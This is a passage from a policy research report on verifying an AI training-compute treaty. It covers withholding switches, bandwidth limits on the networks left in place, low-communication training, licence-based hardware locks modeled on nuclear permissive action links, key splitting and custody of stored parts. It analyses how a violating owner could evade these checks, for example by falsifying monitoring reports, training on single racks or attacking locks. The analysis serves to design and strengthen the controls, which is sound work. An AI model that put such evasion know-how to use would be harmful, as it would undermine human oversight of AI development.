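Withholding the whole switch is still the best option for scale-out networks, and co-packaged optics improves it in some ways. The optical engines go into storage with the switch, so inspectors have far fewer items to track. Unless their makers redesign them too, the network cards at the other end still need transceivers, which the owner can store as before. Replacements should also be harder to make. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* names five companies that each handle a stage of production. But a pluggable switch with compatible optics could replace a co-packaged one, so the agreement has to cover both.

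Reinstalling a co-packaged switch may also take longer. Lambda's engineers worked with Nvidia on the power connection, coolant pressure and fibre routing. Some of the difficulty came from installing a new product for the first time, so a practised crew would be faster.

Storing whole trays is the cruder option. Scale-up switch trays could be stored under a very low limit, but this would greatly reduce inference. Compute trays contain the accelerators, so storing them would cut inference as much as training. Where the network parts cannot be removed, as with soldered optical engines, the remaining option is to lock the links in place.

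For future machines, an agreement could require manufacturers to include a removable part. Five rules would cover most of what inspectors need:

1. Every fast link between groups above an agreed size passes through the removable part.
2. A technician can take it out from the front, without draining coolant or dismantling a tray.
3. Storage and user traffic run through separate hardware with limited bandwidth.
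4. Each part has a serial number that inspectors can read while it is installed, and an empty socket is easy to see.
5. The part fits only one type of machine, and its maker records every unit sold.

The last rule conflicts with operators' desire for common standards, which let them buy from several suppliers and keep prices down. The other rules require operators to give up less, and Nvidia's socketed engines, its modular network bays and Huawei's separate switch racks already come close to meeting some of them.

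New rules agreed in 2027 might not change the hardware in data centres until about 2030. Zuo and colleagues write that a system like CloudMatrix usually takes several years to design and deploy, and Nvidia has already announced its next few racks. Machines installed before the change would still need one of the other options.

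## What accelerators can do without the withheld part

With the scale-out network in storage, a violator can still train on each rack separately, or try to link racks through the networks that remain for inference. This matters more the lower the agreement's limit on training compute. A single rack would need decades or centuries to perform 10^27 operations, but only months or even weeks to perform 10^24, the limit for one training run in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

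### Gradients and tokens

Data-parallel training uses many copies of the model, called replicas. Each replica predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout its own share of the text, then works backwards from its errors to calculate a gradient for every parameter. The replicas exchange and average these gradients, then all apply the same correction, so they stay identical. Without the exchange, the owner would end up with many models, each trained on a fraction of the text, instead of one trained on all of it.

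Inference has no backward pass, so it produces no gradients. The only traffic is the text of questions and answers, which is tiny compared with a full set of gradients.

### The bandwidth gap

Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for the largest Llama 3.1 model, assuming pods of 128 H100s:

1. The model has 405 billion parameters, and each gradient takes up two bytes. A full set is therefore about 810 gigabytes.
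2. A training step took about 6.2 seconds. Each pod has to send and receive a full set in that time, or about 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction.
3. For inference, Meta reported reading about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which scales to 40,000 for a pod. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The pod needs about 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s).
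4. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

A violator could narrow this gap with low-communication training, in which replicas train separately for many steps and then exchange a compressed record of their changes. Scher and Thiergart allow for exchanges 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. Each pod would then move about 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). They suggest a limit of one megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 KB/s. This is slightly more than inference requires and about a hundredth of what the low-communication run requires.

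They also considered dividing one very deep model among 128 pods, which would pass intermediate results to each other instead of gradients. At 1 Mb/s, such a model could process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the intermediate results were compressed a hundredfold. Llama's training run processed about 2.6 million per second.

The limit already looks tight for newer hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each accelerator in a group of 72 recent ones running DeepSeek-R1 may process up to 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, the group would need 1.4 MB/s, more than ten times the suggested limit. Ordinary training of the same model, at ten seconds per step, would need about 134 GB/s in each direction. If low-communication methods reduced that by the same factor of 10,000, training would need only about nine times as much bandwidth as inference. Compressing the text would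 widen the gap again, and Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is probably achievable.

After a separation, these figures apply to the networks that remain. In the Nvidia cluster with two 400-gigabit storage links per eight-accelerator server, 128 accelerators would have 1,600 GB/s of storage bandwidth, 12 times what ordinary training of the Llama model needs. If the storage network's upper layers can carry the traffic, removing the compute switches would hardly slow the training run.

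If the storage network always ran at 1 Mb/s, models would take months to load. Scher and Thiergart would allow a period of high bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading each model onto a server the inspectors trust, checking it there and then sending it into the cluster. The second method seems safer because the outgoing link could stay slow throughout. Loading a model only moves data into the cluster, whereas replicas in training have to send as much as they receive.

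### The 2026 prototype

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published tests of such a limit on real accelerators. Their cluster had two servers, each with two A100s (Nvidia accelerators from 2020), joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds.

They trained two language models, an 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. For comparison, they ran inference with models that produce text, images and video.

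| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Bursts of about 700 KB/s |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |

One alarm was set at 1 MB/s and a second at more than 2 GB in an hour. Text and video stayed well below the first threshold, but image generation came close to it at a very low request rate. A busy image service would need a higher limit or a separate arrangement.

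The low-communication test used DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. The servers exchanged results only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still went off, because each exchange was clearly different from inference traffic.

Detecting a run does not stop it, however. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would have stretched the transfer of 100 gigabytes to about 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary run seems to have taken less than an hour and a half, so the limit would have slowed this small run roughly twentyfold and a larger model even more.

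Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the prototype's weaknesses. It was tested on only four accelerators with small models, so the results provide little evidence about a production cluster, which may divide one model among dozens of accelerators in several ways at once. The monitoring program runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its reports. It also covers only the main network link and the connections inside each server, not the management networks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, like some other analysts, doubt that restricting the network alone would do much to slow reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that consists largely of inference.

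Physical removal avoids false reports, since an inspector can see that a switch is missing. But false reports are still possible for any network that stays in place. A slow link that carries user traffic needs either a limiter that the owner cannot reprogram or hardware that cannot run faster. Scher and Thiergart add that a wireless link as fast as a 5G phone connection might be enough for low-communication training, so each pod may need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

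### How far low-communication training has come

In each round of DiLoCo, every replica starts from the same parameters, θ, takes H training steps on its own data, and arrives at slightly different parameters, θ_m. The replicas exchange only the differences, θ − θ_m, which a second procedure averages and uses to update the shared model. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, often between 30 and 500.

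The savings come with a loss of quality, because the replicas move in different directions while they work alone, and averaging loses some of what they learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss as the method's central limitation. The loss grows with the number of replicas. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one replica to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. The group roughly extrapolates that 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computing as a normal run to reach the same result.

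The table lists the main published runs. Those described as "internet" joined machines at different sites through ordinary connections.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Network | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, up to 112 H100s | 18% of the time spent on communication |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | Lower scores than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in one comparison |
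| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 5.5% of the time spent on communication |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | 9 billion | 141 billion | Links between groups of Google TPUs | Little or no loss of quality |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | Internet, 48 A100s in five data centres | About 35% slower while training |

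Covenant-72B is the most advanced of the completed models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants could join and leave freely, with about 17 contributing at a time. Each trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text in a normal data centre. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and the two models' data differed too much for a strict comparison. Clark, in the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

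Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly half the draft agreement's limit, by a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A 1 Mb/s link would have made the run impractical. Even after compression, each participant's update was about two gigabytes, which would have taken more than four hours to send at that speed. Receiving updates from 19 others, as the participants did, would have taken more than three days.

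Orion-100B is larger but is weaker evidence, because its developers stopped training after two days due to the cost, so nobody knows how good the finished model would have been. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the developers divided each copy of the model among 16 accelerators at different sites and compressed the intermediate results 64-fold. The accelerators trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one data centre. They also paused for 22 minutes after every 100 minutes of training, which lowered the overall speed to about 53%.

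Google developed its version so that a training run could continue when chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the accelerators into eight groups that never wait for one another and exchange a small piece of the model at each step. A model with 5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the method kept the hardware doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training with software that adapts to failures. AI companies therefore have good commercial reasons to keep reducing the bandwidth that training needs, whether or not any agreement restricts it.

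Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest conventional ones. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, they would need more than five years to catch up. But Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to limit these projects more than bandwidth does. The owner of a separated cluster doesn't have that shortage, because it still has all its accelerators.

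If an owner has 100,000 GB200 accelerators in 1,389 racks, and each accelerator performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the intact cluster would reach 10^27 operations in about 116 days. If the racks could exchange results only over a remaining network, Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that the run would need about four times as much computing, or nearly 16 months. This estimate is very rough because it extends results from eight replicas to more than a thousand, and Cruz thinks that returns already diminish beyond a couple of dozen. Still, a fourfold slowdown is much smaller than the hundredfold slowdown that a tight bandwidth limit aims for. The limit on the remaining networks therefore has to be tight, and the parties have to revise it as methods improve. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that endangers verification, which could include work on low-communication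 training.

### One rack with no outside network

Even a perfect separation leaves the links inside each rack. Nvidia rates each of the 72 accelerators in a GB200 rack at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. (Its advertised figure is twice as high, but assumes a shortcut that skips half the multiplications and that training rarely uses.) If the rack achieves 40% of its rating:

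72 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (7.2 × 10^16) ≈ 1.4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 161 days

The assumption of 40% is realistic for a skilled team, since GB200s with well-tuned software have trained large mixture-of-experts models at 37 to 42% of this rating. The rack would also have enough memory. A model suited to this amount of computing might have about 90 billion parameters. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, the parameters, gradients and other training state would take up about 1.5 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes.

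A more cautious figure comes from Marin, a recent public project that began at Stanford University. It is training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are used for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) describes a plan to perform 2.7 × 10^24 operations on 11 GB200 racks in about three months. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the main stage was due to finish on 1 December. At the planned speed, one rack would need about a year to perform 10^24 operations. But Marin's team had to write its own software for dividing the model among accelerators, and a government with a large budget could probably do better.

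The estimate could also be too high. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of the rated speed in their cost estimates. GB200s are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so a rack would need only 64 days under these assumptions.

The newest racks are faster still. Nvidia rates each accelerator in its 2026 Vera Rubin rack at about 4 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit. The table assumes 40% of the rated speed in every row, which is probably too high for the last one because memory speed has risen much less than arithmetic speed.

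| Accelerators still connected | Arithmetic | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB200 compute tray (4) | 16-bit | 7.9 years | 79 years | 7,900 years |
| GB200 rack (72) | 16-bit | 161 days | 4.4 years | 440 years |
| GB200 rack (72) | 8-bit | 80 days | 2.2 years | 220 years |
| Vera Rubin rack (72) | 16-bit | 100 days | 2.8 years | 280 years |
| Vera Rubin rack (72) | 8-bit | 23 days | 230 days | 63 years |

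Under a limit of 10^27, separation into racks works well, and faster chips will not change that soon. Under a limit of 10^24, separation still helps against a quick breakout, because an intact cluster of 100,000 accelerators could reach the limit in hours. But a violator who trains on a single rack never has to open the store, so the seals provide no warning and the violator loses no time to reassembly. With the 60-day response time of the earlier examples, others would have about 100 days to notice a run on a GB200 rack. In the fastest Vera Rubin case, the run would finish before they could respond, even if they noticed it immediately.

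A violator could also run all the racks separately. The 1,389 racks in the earlier example could not train one large model together, but each could train its own smaller model. This would help with research, which involves many experiments besides the final training run. The draft agreement requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 operations, and an isolated GB200 rack could reach that level in about 39 hours.

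A designer can work backwards from the limit to the largest group that may stay connected:

group size = limit ÷ (useful operations per second of each accelerator × minimum time in seconds)

If the limit is 10^24 operations and reaching it must take at least two years, each group can have about 16 GB200s (four compute trays) at the 16-bit rate, or two Vera Rubin accelerators at the 8-bit rate. Splitting racks into groups this small would mean withholding the scale-up switches too, and would make large models much less efficient to serve. With such a low limit, it would be better to leave the racks whole and have inspectors monitor what runs inside them.

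## Removing a part or locking it with a code

An owner could also leave the network in place but lock it so that it runs at full speed only after someone supplies a code. The United States began fitting code locks to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. The United States developed it to keep control of its bombs on allied bases in Europe. Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany, including the weapons scientist Harold Agnew, reportedly found an aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs and ready to take off, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

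President Kennedy wondered whether this kind of control was even legal. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to allies until there were plans to fit locks. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. An attached note by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, lists four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

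1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner expected the available locks to achieve the first aim and to deter the unauthorised use described in the third. The fourth would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the largest of five programmes, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The following spring, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

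Most technical details are still secret. In a design from 1961, a small receiver deep inside the weapon interrupts the arming circuits until the right code arrives through a cable. The code only makes arming possible, and crews need a separate, authenticated order to use the weapon. The first electromechanical locks took four digits, which gives 10,000 possible codes, so a patient thief could have tried them all. Later types take six or twelve digits and limit the number of attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed ten attempts, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. After too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, the weapon stops working and has to go back to the factory.

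No one is publicly known to have defeated one of these locks to set off a weapon. This is weak evidence of their strength, because no one is known to have seriously tried. The locks also spread slowly. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the American defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no locks.

A related lock on the Minuteman, an American land-based missile, shows how an owner can defeat its own safeguard. Blair (2015), who had served in a launch crew, recalls that until 1977 the unlocking panel had to be set to eight zeros, and every crew knew this. The Air Force told Congress that such a code had never been used to enable or launch the missile, but Blair cites a 1973 Air Force manual that gives 00000000 as the normal setting. In 1977 the Air Force replaced the panels and began sending the code with the launch order. It wanted to let one of the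 two crew members sleep on duty, so it needed a technical safeguard for when only one person was awake.

### Whom the lock has to stop

Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that the locks should stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, and identifies allies as the original motivation. The list does not include the American government. Two of that government's own agencies supply the codes for the Minuteman, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*.

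An AI agreement has to bind the owner of the hardware. A government that held the only code to its own clusters could open them whenever it liked, so another party has to hold the code or share control of it. The lock also has to meet Wiesner's fourth and hardest aim against the owner, who is much better placed to defeat it than a thief would be. A thief may get one weapon and a few days to work on it, while the owner of a cluster has 100,000 identical accelerators, years to learn how the lock works, and the freedom to ruin some of them in the process.

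### Locks for AI hardware

The closest counterpart to the nuclear code is an operating licence that expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator, each controlling some piece of circuitry the chip needs:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its piece of circuitry switched off.
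2. Each block generates a random number that it will not use again, called a nonce. The owner sends the nonces to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs each nonce with a secret private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block switches its circuitry off again.

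An old licence does not work because it matches an old nonce. The issuer can therefore stop a chip by declining to sign its next licence, without sending it a signal. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip like the H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also suggests delivering licences on physical media, so a locked chip would not need an internet connection.

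*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing that goes into one model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the accelerator. The guarantee processor would also stop the accelerator unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, perhaps every three months. Changing the rules could require signatures from several states.

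The simplest option is to lock the network. Scher and Thiergart's switch with a visible slow setting, described earlier, could have a code lock on its fast setting, with no changes to the accelerators.

Two reviews rate how ready these ideas are for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, grade readiness as high, medium or low.

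| Mechanism | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) | Barnett and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Licences using the security features of existing chips | Near-term, but not against a state with physical access | Low |
| Off-switches built into new chips | Requires research and development | Low |
| FlexHEG | Requires research and development | Low |
| Bandwidth limits in data-centre equipment | Near-term | High |
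| Training runs that several parties must approve by cryptographic signature | Speculative | Not rated separately |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, the technology was still classed among ideas without working prototypes. One estimate for chip-based mechanisms in general is 18 months to four years of development, then another four years until enough chips have them. If work began in earnest now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034.

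### Splitting the key

Suppose the code to a cluster is 7391 and two states must agree before anyone can use it. A trusted device picks a random number, 2856, and gives it to the first state. It gives 5545 to the second. To recover the code, the states add their numbers digit by digit and drop any tens: 2 + 5 = 7; 8 + 5 = 13, which becomes 3; 5 + 4 = 9; and 6 + 5 = 11, which becomes 1. A state that has only one of the numbers learns nothing about the code, because all 10,000 codes remain equally likely.

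Cutting the code in half would be much weaker, because a state that knew the first two of four digits would have only 100 combinations left to try. Some early American combination locks had four-digit codes split this way between two people, which was adequate when neither had much time alone with the weapon.

Even if a code is split well, the owner may learn it and keep it once the two states have combined their numbers. Licences avoid this problem. The chip can hold two public keys and accept a licence only if both states have signed the same nonce. Neither state reveals its private key, and the next licence needs both signatures again. Petrie recommends a requirement of this kind partly because a thief would then have to steal several keys.

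The choice of signatories matters more than the mathematics. Suppose the owner's government, a rival government and a neutral body each hold a key. If any two signatures are enough, the owner's government and the neutral body can unlock the cluster over the rival's objection. If all three are necessary, any one of them can keep it locked forever. One compromise would let any two renew the licences for inference but require the rival's signature for training at full scale. Nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists basic open questions, including what happens when a signatory does not respond.

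### What a lock takes on trust from mathematics

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common digital signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, and fixes both the algorithm and the public key in the chip's circuitry. This prevents the owner from substituting another key, but it also means that if someone finds a way to produce valid signatures without the private key, the only remedy is to replace the chips.

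This risk became harder to dismiss on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Both made the discovery while testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, a software patch cannot remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods either. A designer therefore cannot tell whether ECDSA is affected, and should not rely on it for a lock that has to last for years.

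An agreement between rivals is in particular danger if one side learns of a weakness first. The companies reported their findings to the American government before telling the public. If Chinese and American clusters had already been locked using one of the affected algorithms, one party might have learned to forge licences for its own chips while the other still trusted the locks. Petrie's threat model includes states with such secret knowledge.

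The alternative is the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards institute, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers as well. The two companies state that their findings do not affect these standards. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies backed the government's call to adopt them as soon as possible. New locks should use post-quantum signatures from the start. These are much longer than ECDSA signatures, so the blocks would probably need more circuitry than Petrie estimated.

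Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate standard, but experts had studied it for two years. A lock should therefore combine several algorithms and require a valid signature under each.

Petrie would also include some blocks that use no cryptography. Such a block shares 10,000 secret random bits with the issuer. For each licence, the block picks 50 of these bits at random, and the licence must contain them. After 100 licences, an attacker who had copied every one would know at most half of the bits and would typically have to guess 25 of the next 50, which takes about 2^25 (34 million) attempts. If the block allows one attempt per second, the attack takes about a year. However, the method works only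 if the bits stay secret, and the owner has the chip that contains them.

### Lock or removal

| | Removing a part | Locking it with a code |
|---|---|---|
| Existing hardware | Works on most clusters | Needs new chips, new network equipment or less secure firmware |
| Lawful release | Probably weeks | Minutes or hours once the parties have signed |
| Owner with years of access | Can collect substitutes | Can study the lock, and one flaw may open every chip |
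| Remote sabotage | Not possible, though the holder may keep the parts | Possible if the issuer stops signing |
| Visibility | An inspector can see the empty space | An inspector has to test the hardware |
| Trust in the designer | Little needed | A great deal needed |

The main advantage of a lock is that it can be released quickly. Governments may want to restart a cluster for an approved project, or lift the agreement, without paying technicians to plug in hundreds of thousands of parts. But once the lock is open, it no longer delays use of the cluster. Wiesner pointed out in 1962 that if the officer on site held the combination, the weapons would be as ready for use as before.

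The delay from a lock is also hard to predict. An owner that leaves the agreement may have to wait until it can get new accelerators if the lock holds, but perhaps only a few hours if it fails. The delay depends largely on whether the attack has to be repeated for each chip. Suppose a laboratory needs a day to cut through the security blocks on one chip. Fifty laboratories would then need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to unlock 100,000 accelerators. A forged licence could unlock all of them in an afternoon. Using different keys for different batches would limit the damage from a stolen key, but would not help against a flaw in the algorithm.

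There is little reason to trust a lock built into existing chips. The H100 has keys fused in at the factory and runs only signed firmware, but Nvidia developed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not stop a physical attack on the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's equivalent for ordinary processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip mechanisms as severe and unsolved, and warns that fixing a hardware flaw could require replacing millions of expensive chips. This is a reason to put the lock in a network card or switch, which costs far less to replace.

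Locking only the scale-out network would also ease some fears about sabotage. If licences control the accelerators, a rival that stops signing can shut down every service that runs on them, and an attacker who destroys all copies of the signing keys can disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests distributed backups and licences that last for days. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the fuses remotely. Even so, few governments would give a rival the power to shut down computers that their hospitals and armed forces use. If the lock covers only the scale-out network, the worst a rival can do is prevent large-scale training, which the agreement forbids anyway.

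Trust in the designer may be the hardest problem for an agreement between the United States and China. China would worry about a hidden way to disable Nvidia's accelerators, while the United States would worry about a hidden second key in a lock designed by Huawei. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* keeps the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them. All this takes years of joint work, and the two states may not have that long. Removing a switch, by contrast, requires them to agree only that the cluster cannot train without it.

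Removal is the better choice for existing clusters. A lock is more useful on new equipment, for restricting networks that have to stay in place, or as a second barrier.

### A lock on the machine and a part in storage

Wiesner's note already described using a removable part and a code together. Some bombs could not easily be fitted with the new lock. On these, a combination lock would cover the arming plug's socket and the plug would be kept in a self-destructing safe, so a thief would have to get past both the lock and the safe.

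For an AI cluster, the scheme could work as follows:

1. The owner puts the scale-out switches and the transceivers at the accelerators into storage, under seal.
2. The network cards stay in the servers. Without a current licence, they run only at a low speed.
3. When the parties agree to restart training, the parts come back and inspectors check the installation. Both sides then sign the licences.

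Someone who raids the store, or an owner who buys substitute switches, still has to defeat the lock on the network cards, and someone who forges a licence still has no switches to connect the cards to. In racks with network cards built into the compute trays, the integration that makes removal difficult would strengthen the lock, because the owner could not easily swap the cards for unlocked ones. But the cards would need secure licence checking, which would probably mean a new model of card, and inspectors would have to make sure that the owner did not add other cards.

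The owner can attack the lock while technicians reinstall the switches, so the total delay is the longer of the two delays, not their sum. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which training takes 90 days, reassembly takes 30 days and others need 60 days to respond. Others notice a broken seal or an open attack on the lock within 5 days, but need 20 days to recognise forbidden training on an intact cluster.

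| Arrangement | Warning margin if the lock takes 90 days to break | Warning margin if the owner has already broken it in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lock only | 115 days | 10 days |
| Parts in storage only | 55 days | 55 days |
| Both | 115 days | 55 days |

Because nobody can be sure that a lock has not already failed, the parties should rely only on the 55 days that storage provides and treat any delay from the lock as extra. They could also put another lock inside the stored switches. The owner could not work on those switches until it had them back, so some of the time needed to break the lock would add to the reassembly time. The added delay would be shorter if the owner had identical switches elsewhere to practise on.

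## Deciding who holds the parts

Once the switches and transceivers are out of the cluster, the owner can store them under foreign seals, an international body can hold them on the owner's soil or abroad, or a third country can hold them. The choice determines whether a government that wants to recover the parts without permission must cut a seal, expel foreign staff or take the parts from another state.

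| | Owner, under foreign seals | International body, on the owner's soil | International body, abroad | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the store | The owner, though an alarm sounds | The body's staff, and the owner in an emergency | The body's staff | The host government |
| What seizure looks like | Breaking a seal | Expelling or overpowering foreign staff | An attack on the host country | An attack on the host, or a host that changes sides |
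| Retrieval without permission | Hours | Hours to days | Unrealistic | Only with the host's help |
| Retrieval with permission | Hours | Days | Days by air, weeks by sea | Days by air, weeks by sea |
| Lawful withdrawal | Inspectors leave and the parts stay | The body hands over the parts after a notice period | The body ships them back after a notice period | The host ships them back, if it keeps its word |
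| Who pays for loss | The owner | Whichever side is at fault | The body, or a host at fault | The host, if the contract says so |
| Exposure to attack or theft | Depends on the owner's guards | The owner's police guard it, and foreign staff watch | One attack could destroy several states' parts | As for a body abroad, plus pressure on a small host |

The retrieval times are rough estimates and leave out reinstallation. The 3,472 switches of a large cluster would fill about ten 40-foot shipping containers if packing tripled their volume, and lorries could take these across most countries in a few days. Moving the store to a distant depot in the same country therefore adds little delay when reassembly takes 30 days, as in the earlier invented example. Custody greatly affects the delay only when the owner cannot recover the parts at all.

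### When the owner keeps the key

Nepal used the first arrangement after a ten-year war between its government and Maoist rebels. The *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), in the PA-X database of peace agreements, gives the terms. The Maoist army put its weapons into containers at seven main camps. The United Nations supplied a lock for each container, a camera that covered the site day and night, and a device that recorded every opening. Opening a door set off sirens in the UN office and the camp commander's office unless someone had first switched off the alarm for an inspection. The commander kept the key, so the Maoists could have taken back their weapons within minutes, and the UN could only have reported it.

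The Maoists registered 3,475 weapons, according to United Nations (2007). They could keep 525 of these for guards, with 30 at each main camp and 15 at each of 21 smaller ones. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* records that they kept another 96 to protect their leaders, which would leave 2,854 in the containers. The Nepal Army locked up 2,855 of its own weapons on the same terms. The seals covered only the weapons each side had declared. UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms, fighters outside camps* describes reports of unregistered weapons elsewhere, which the Maoist leaders denied.

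The arrangement lasted five years, and the two armies did not go back to war. This is only modest evidence that seals work, because the Maoists had entered parliament and had other reasons to keep the peace.

The monitors' mandate proved to be a weak point. The UN Security Council ended the mission on 15 January 2011 at the government's request. Three weeks earlier, United Nations (2010) reported that the parties had no agreed plan for replacing it. The parties agreed on one "at the last hour", the head of the mission said in UN News' *Nepal* (2011), and a committee of the Nepali parties took over.

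In May 2011 a rival party demanded the weapons, and the Maoists refused to give up even the keys. They agreed to hand over the keys in September, but commanders at one of the seven camps kept theirs because they had no formal order, according to Republica's *Keys handed over in six cantonments*. The following April, as discipline in the camps broke down, the Nepal Army took over the camps and their weapons. The Hindu reported that the all-party committee had approved the takeover. The army, one of the two original enemies, thus ended up with both sides' weapons.

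An AI agreement that leaves the parts with their owner should therefore name the monitors' successor in advance and prevent any single party from ending the monitors' mandate. It should also specify who takes charge if the company that owns the cluster goes bankrupt or its government collapses.

### An international body on the owner's soil

The most detailed model is a uranium store in Kazakhstan belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. This "fuel bank" can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel in the usual way. The uranium never belonged to Kazakhstan, so the case differs from that of a cluster owner. But the agreement between the two, IAEA's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government of the Republic of Kazakhstan*, sets out how a state can host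 a store that it does not control:

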